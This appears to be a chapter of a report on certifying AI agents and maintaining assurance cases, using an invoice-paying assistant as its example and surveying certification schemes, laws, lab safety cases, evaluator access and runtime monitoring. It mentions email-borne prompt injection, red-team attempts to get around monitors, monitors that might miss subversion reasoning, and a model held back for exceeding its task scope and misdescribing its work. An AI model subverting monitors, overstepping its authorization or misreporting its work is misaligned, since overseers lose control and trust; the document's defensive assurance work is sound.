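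## Issuing a certificate and deciding when it lapses

Once reviewers have dealt with the serious defeaters, an independent body has to decide whether to vouch for the claim and for how long. At the end of 2026, none of the main schemes, laws or voluntary agreements on AI requires a joint claim like the invoice assistant's. AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, comes closest.

### Schemes for agents and for their testers

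AIUC-1 is an AI agent certification owned by AIUC, a company that also insures AI agents. Its backers present it as an equivalent of SOC 2, a common audit of how technology suppliers protect customers' data. Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 covers prompt injection and unauthorized actions by agents, which earlier certifications leave out. Zeltser thinks the certificate has yet to earn credibility.

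Several organizations share the work of certifying an agent. BSI, the British standards body, audits the developer's governance, policies and controls, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Testers then attack the agent and look for invented facts, unsafe tool use, data leaks and unreliable behavior. An audit firm such as Sensiba compares this evidence with the scheme's requirements and reports to AIUC, which issues the certificate. The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment also covers how the developer defines and documents the agent's use case and monitors the agent after release.

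This process combines a checklist with tests, and the developer doesn't have to supply an argument connecting them. A documented use case records part of the environment, but may omit who can edit the order database. The scheme covers reliability and security, but not in a single claim.

Sensiba says that developers fix the weaknesses found in testing before they receive the certificate. This is reasonable, but each fix creates a new deployment. A buyer should ask whether the testers repeated all their tests after the last fix or only the ones the agent had failed.

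CREST, a nonprofit that accredits cybersecurity firms, introduced a standard for AI security testing in August 2026. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) explains that CREST accredits the firms that do the testing, not the systems they test. According to Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers*, buyers previously had no independent way to tell whether a testing firm understood attacks such as prompt injection. Accreditation would help support goal G8 in the invoice assistant's case, which relies on a skilled red team. A trial with planted flaws would be better evidence because it measures how that team performs on that assistant.

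The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO)'s *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) advise testers on how to assess security protections for agents. They could help someone evaluate a filter that the invoice assistant uses, but they don't lead to a certificate for the assistant itself. Both security companies and testing laboratories contributed to the guidelines. AMTSO circulated a draft in June and adopted the final version on September 2, according to its *Documents* page.

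### Laws and the White House accord

Article 15 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) comes closer to the joint claim than most of these schemes. It requires "high-risk" AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lifecycle. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and design the system to resist outsiders' attempts to change its behavior by exploiting its weaknesses. Article 13 also requires the instructions to describe the system's intended purpose and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce its accuracy or security, which serve as environmental assumptions.

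Providers may assess their own systems for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists. Paying suppliers isn't a listed use, so the invoice assistant would probably fall outside Article 15. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

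Technical standards will give providers a more detailed list to work from. One of the first is EN 18286, which sets requirements for a provider's quality management system, according to EVS's *EN 18286 supporting compliance with the AI Act* (2026). Good management makes a sound product more likely, but an auditor could approve a provider's procedures without learning how often its agent fails.

American measures focus on the companies that build the most capable models. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

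Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, agreeing to have internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They are to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass very different audits.

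| Scheme | What someone assesses | Argument, checklist or tests | Completion and injection resistance | Environmental assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | An agent and its developer | Checklist and tests | Both, but not as a joint claim | Partly, in the documented use case |
| CREST standard | A testing firm | Checklist | Neither, since it accredits testers | None for any agent |
| AMTSO guidelines | A security product for agents | Guidance on tests | Security | None certified |
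| EU AI Act, Article 15 | A high-risk AI system | Legal requirements, with documents and tests | Accuracy and security, as separate duties | Yes, in the instructions for use |
| Illinois SB 315 | A large frontier developer | Audit | Neither, for a particular agent | None for a buyer's deployment |
| White House accord | A frontier developer's controls | Audit, with no set method | Neither, for a particular agent | None for a buyer's deployment |

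A buyer who wants the joint claim certified today would have to write it into a contract and hire an assessor to examine the case. An AIUC-1 certificate could save that assessor some work by supplying evidence about access controls and adversarial tests.

### How laboratories use safety cases

AI laboratories are making explicit safety arguments more often, mostly for decisions about their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover this stage of training but not deployment, as The Indian Express'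 *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes.

Several senior managers would review each case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers responsible for the run would also answer for the safety case in their performance reviews, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (杨, 2026). A veto is a useful defense against approval based on a slide show, which the Nimrod safety case received, if the managers read the argument. However, all of them would still work for the company that wants to continue the run.

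By November OpenAI had put safety cases into use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. At each stage, the company evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. During training it relies more on isolating and monitoring the model. Once the model has wider access, its alignment and the controls in the surrounding system matter more. An argument that is sufficient for one stage may therefore fail at the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

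Developers have to consider performance and restraint together. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within the scope of its task and authorization, or describe its work accurately to users. The model was also less "lazy" than earlier ones, meaning it kept working when a task became difficult. OpenAI's head of safety systems described a trade-off between persistence and restraint, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A buyer who tested only task completion might have thought the model was an improvement.

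### What outside assessors may see and publish

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their findings, and that METR may challenge a redaction in public. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access need its approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should hold no shares in the company they assess.

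OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's part most resembles the review of an assurance case, because it will assess four stated claims:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and red teams do not make the model attempt subversion.
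- The model has not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

The evidence for the second and third claims depends on the last one. If monitors could miss the reasoning behind an attempt, finding no attempts would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Transluce will use safety case documents and other material to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, so it is looking for what safety engineers call undermining defeaters.

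The terms also limit what the public will learn. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, according to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) add that assessors cannot read OpenAI's internal messages and can talk freely only to approved employees. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that no standards for such work exist yet.

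Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found no common framework for describing evaluators' access, and warned that limited access, information and time make evaluations less rigorous. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation either. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

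These assessments cover the laboratories' models and practices, not the invoice assistant's payment tool or the firm's clerks. But the firm's assessor could adopt some of the same terms. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, it tried to mark the conclusions that relied on unpublished evidence, as its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. The invoice certificate should similarly list any evidence that the assessor was not allowed to see. The assessor should also be able to interview the accounts clerks without a manager present, because they may otherwise be unwilling to admit that nobody phones the suppliers.

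### Changes that end a certificate

A certificate covers one deployment under stated assumptions, so it can lapse when either changes. For the invoice assistant, the main triggers would be:

| Change | Part of the case that loses support | Work needed for renewal |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or prompt | The limits on forbidden disclosures (G6) and unfinished work (G9) | Repeat both sets of test mornings, with newly written attacks |
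| Changed payment tool | The claim that no email can cause a forbidden payment (G2) | Repeat the proof and the tool's tests, then the test mornings |
| New tool or permission | The claims that money and data have no other way out (G4 and G7) | Review access again, try to get around the monitor, then repeat the test mornings |
| New data source | The list of who can edit the records (Sn5), and the match between test mornings and real work (G14) | Find out who can write to the source, and test with errors and attacks in it |
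| New kind of attack | The claim that future attackers will do no better than the red team (G16) | Give the red team the new method and repeat the attack tests |

The last trigger is unusual because the firm hasn't changed anything. A researcher might publish a way of writing emails that defeats most models, which would make the old red-team result out of date. The certificate therefore needs to name someone who follows new research and can suspend the certificate while the red team tries the method on the agent.

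If every change ended the certificate, firms would have a reason to put off security fixes. The EU's AI Act offers a partial solution. It requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but for a system that keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. The invoice certificate could similarly allow staff to add orders of an existing kind to the database, and it could cover two versions of the prompt if the testers had tested both. Any unplanned change would end the certificate, however small it looked, because a single added sentence can alter how a model treats its emails.

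A certificate also needs an expiry date, since some changes go unnoticed. Certificates under the AI Act can last four or five years, depending on the type of system. That is far too long for an agent that relies on a rented model, because the provider may replace the model much sooner. OpenAI, for example, had intended GPT-6.1 Astra to succeed a model that was less than a month old.

### A new model version in the invoice assistant's case

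Suppose the provider retires the model in deployment 1.0 and offers a newer version. The change would work through the example case like this:

1. The configuration no longer matches the definition of deployment 1.0 (C1), so the certificate lapses on the day of the change, before anyone knows whether the new version is better or worse.
2. The assessor confirms that the payment tool's code, the assistant's permissions and its network access are the same as before. The claim that no email can cause a forbidden payment (G2) still holds, because none of its evidence depends on the model.
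3. The claim that data can leave only through payments and the report (G7) survives for the same reason. So does the claim that the program cannot get stuck (G10), since the program is ordinary code.
4. The 300 attacked mornings (Sn7) and the 1,000 completion mornings (Sn9) describe the old model. The limits of 1.2 percent on disclosures and 4.3 percent on unfinished work therefore have no support.
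5. The red team studies the new version and writes new attacks instead of replaying the old ones.
6. The testers repeat both sets of mornings and add up the new limits.

If the red team again fails on all 300 mornings, the new version can leave work unfinished on up to 34 of the 1,000 completion mornings and still meet the overall limit of 6 percent. With 35 failures, the total rises to just over 6 percent, and the assessor has to refuse renewal or certify a weaker claim. The testers should agree on this pass mark before they start.

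At the earlier price of $0.80 per run, the completion mornings would cost $800. The attacked mornings would cost about $24,000, not including the red team itself, if the team had 100 attempts on each. Repeating these runs for a year of monthly model releases would cost almost $300,000. A small firm would do better to choose a provider that promises to keep serving each version for a year or more.

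The design argument relies on the payment tool's account check, which saves money here as well as preventing theft. Without that check, the firm would also have to stop the assistant from making payments until the new red-team results arrived. Instead, it could let the new version work without a certificate for a few weeks while staff looked through the payment queue and reviewed anything about to leave the firm.

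### Dynamic assurance cases and performance indicators

The firm will notice a new model version if the provider announces it, but many assumptions fail without an announcement. To deal with this, Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* that a safety case stay linked to data from the system in use. This is called a dynamic safety case, or a dynamic assurance case if it also covers other properties. Engineers identify the parts of the argument they are least sure of. They then monitor data about those parts, analyze what the data mean for the claims, and respond by changing the system or the argument.

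Under UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, a manufacturer writes a safety case and attaches *safety performance indicators* to its claims. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold is evidence that a particular claim is false. For example, if a manufacturer claims that its car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians, the indicator could be the number of times the car comes too close per million miles. Too many close passes would count against the claim even if the car had never hit anyone.

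An indicator identifies which claim in the argument is in doubt and what should happen next. An ordinary performance figure isn't linked to the argument in this way, so a falling completion rate might worry the invoice assistant's developer without showing which claim to re-examine. In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024) proposed software that uses such indicators to help developers keep the safety cases for their most capable models up to date.

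The invoice assistant could have these indicators:

| Claim or assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| No email can cause a forbidden payment (G2) | Payments on the bank statement that differ from the order database | 1 | Stop all payments |
| The tool refuses accounts changed without a recorded call (G5) | Recorded calls that are missing from the phone system's own log | 1 | Freeze payments to that supplier |
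| Work is unfinished on at most 4.3 percent of mornings (G9) | Failed mornings in each block of 100 | 9 | Suspend the certificate and retest |
| The mix of work stays similar (A4) | Share of invoices in layouts that the tests did not include | 5 percent in a month | Test the new layouts |
| The provider serves the same model version (G15) | Changed answers on a fixed set of old invoices, run each night | More than in any earlier week | Ask the provider, and retest if the version has changed |

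The thresholds differ because a single wrong payment disproves an exact claim such as G2, whereas a few failed mornings are consistent with G9. G9's threshold therefore has to allow for chance. If the true failure rate were 4.3 percent, nine or more failures in 100 mornings would occur about 3 percent of the time. Nine is a reasonable threshold if staff check it once per block, but checking after every morning would produce more false alarms.

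This indicator is slow because a hundred working mornings take about five months, and even if the true failure rate had doubled to 8.6 percent, a block of 100 would have only about an even chance of crossing the threshold. Signals about the assumptions can arrive much earlier. For example, the share of invoices in unfamiliar layouts can rise within days, possibly before the assistant has misread any of them.

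### How a monitor can signal a broken assumption

A runtime monitor already observes every tool call, so it can also check many of the assumptions. The contracts of Xiao and colleagues, for example, mark a run as "idle" when the environment has violated the contract's assumptions.

The firm should count idle runs separately from successes and failures. A run in which the assumption failed provides little evidence about whether the assistant meets its guarantee, but it counts toward the rate at which the assumption fails. If the case allows for database trouble on 0.2 percent of mornings, the firm should expect about one such morning every two years. Three in one year would be good evidence that the allowance is too small.

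Someone also has to act on the signal. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend pausing a training run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, 杨 reports. The payment tool could likewise stop if staff had not looked at a mismatch within an hour. The guidelines also recommend storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, according to The Indian Express. The assistant's monitoring log needs the same protection, because an attacker who can edit it can hide the broken assumption.

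Attackers can also set off alarms on purpose. If ten refused payments were enough to suspend the certificate, a competitor could stop the firm's payments by sending ten crude attacks that the payment tool blocks. A rise in refusals should therefore lead to an investigation, while automatic suspension should depend on events that an outsider cannot easily cause.

Some assumptions can't be checked from the tool calls. If a clerk records a phone call that never took place, the monitor finds the record it expects and allows the payment. Comparing the record with the phone system's log would expose the false record, but it wouldn't catch a clerk who called the number in the attacker's email. To catch that, someone other than the clerk could phone a random sample of suppliers each month, using the numbers already on file, and ask whether they had changed banks.
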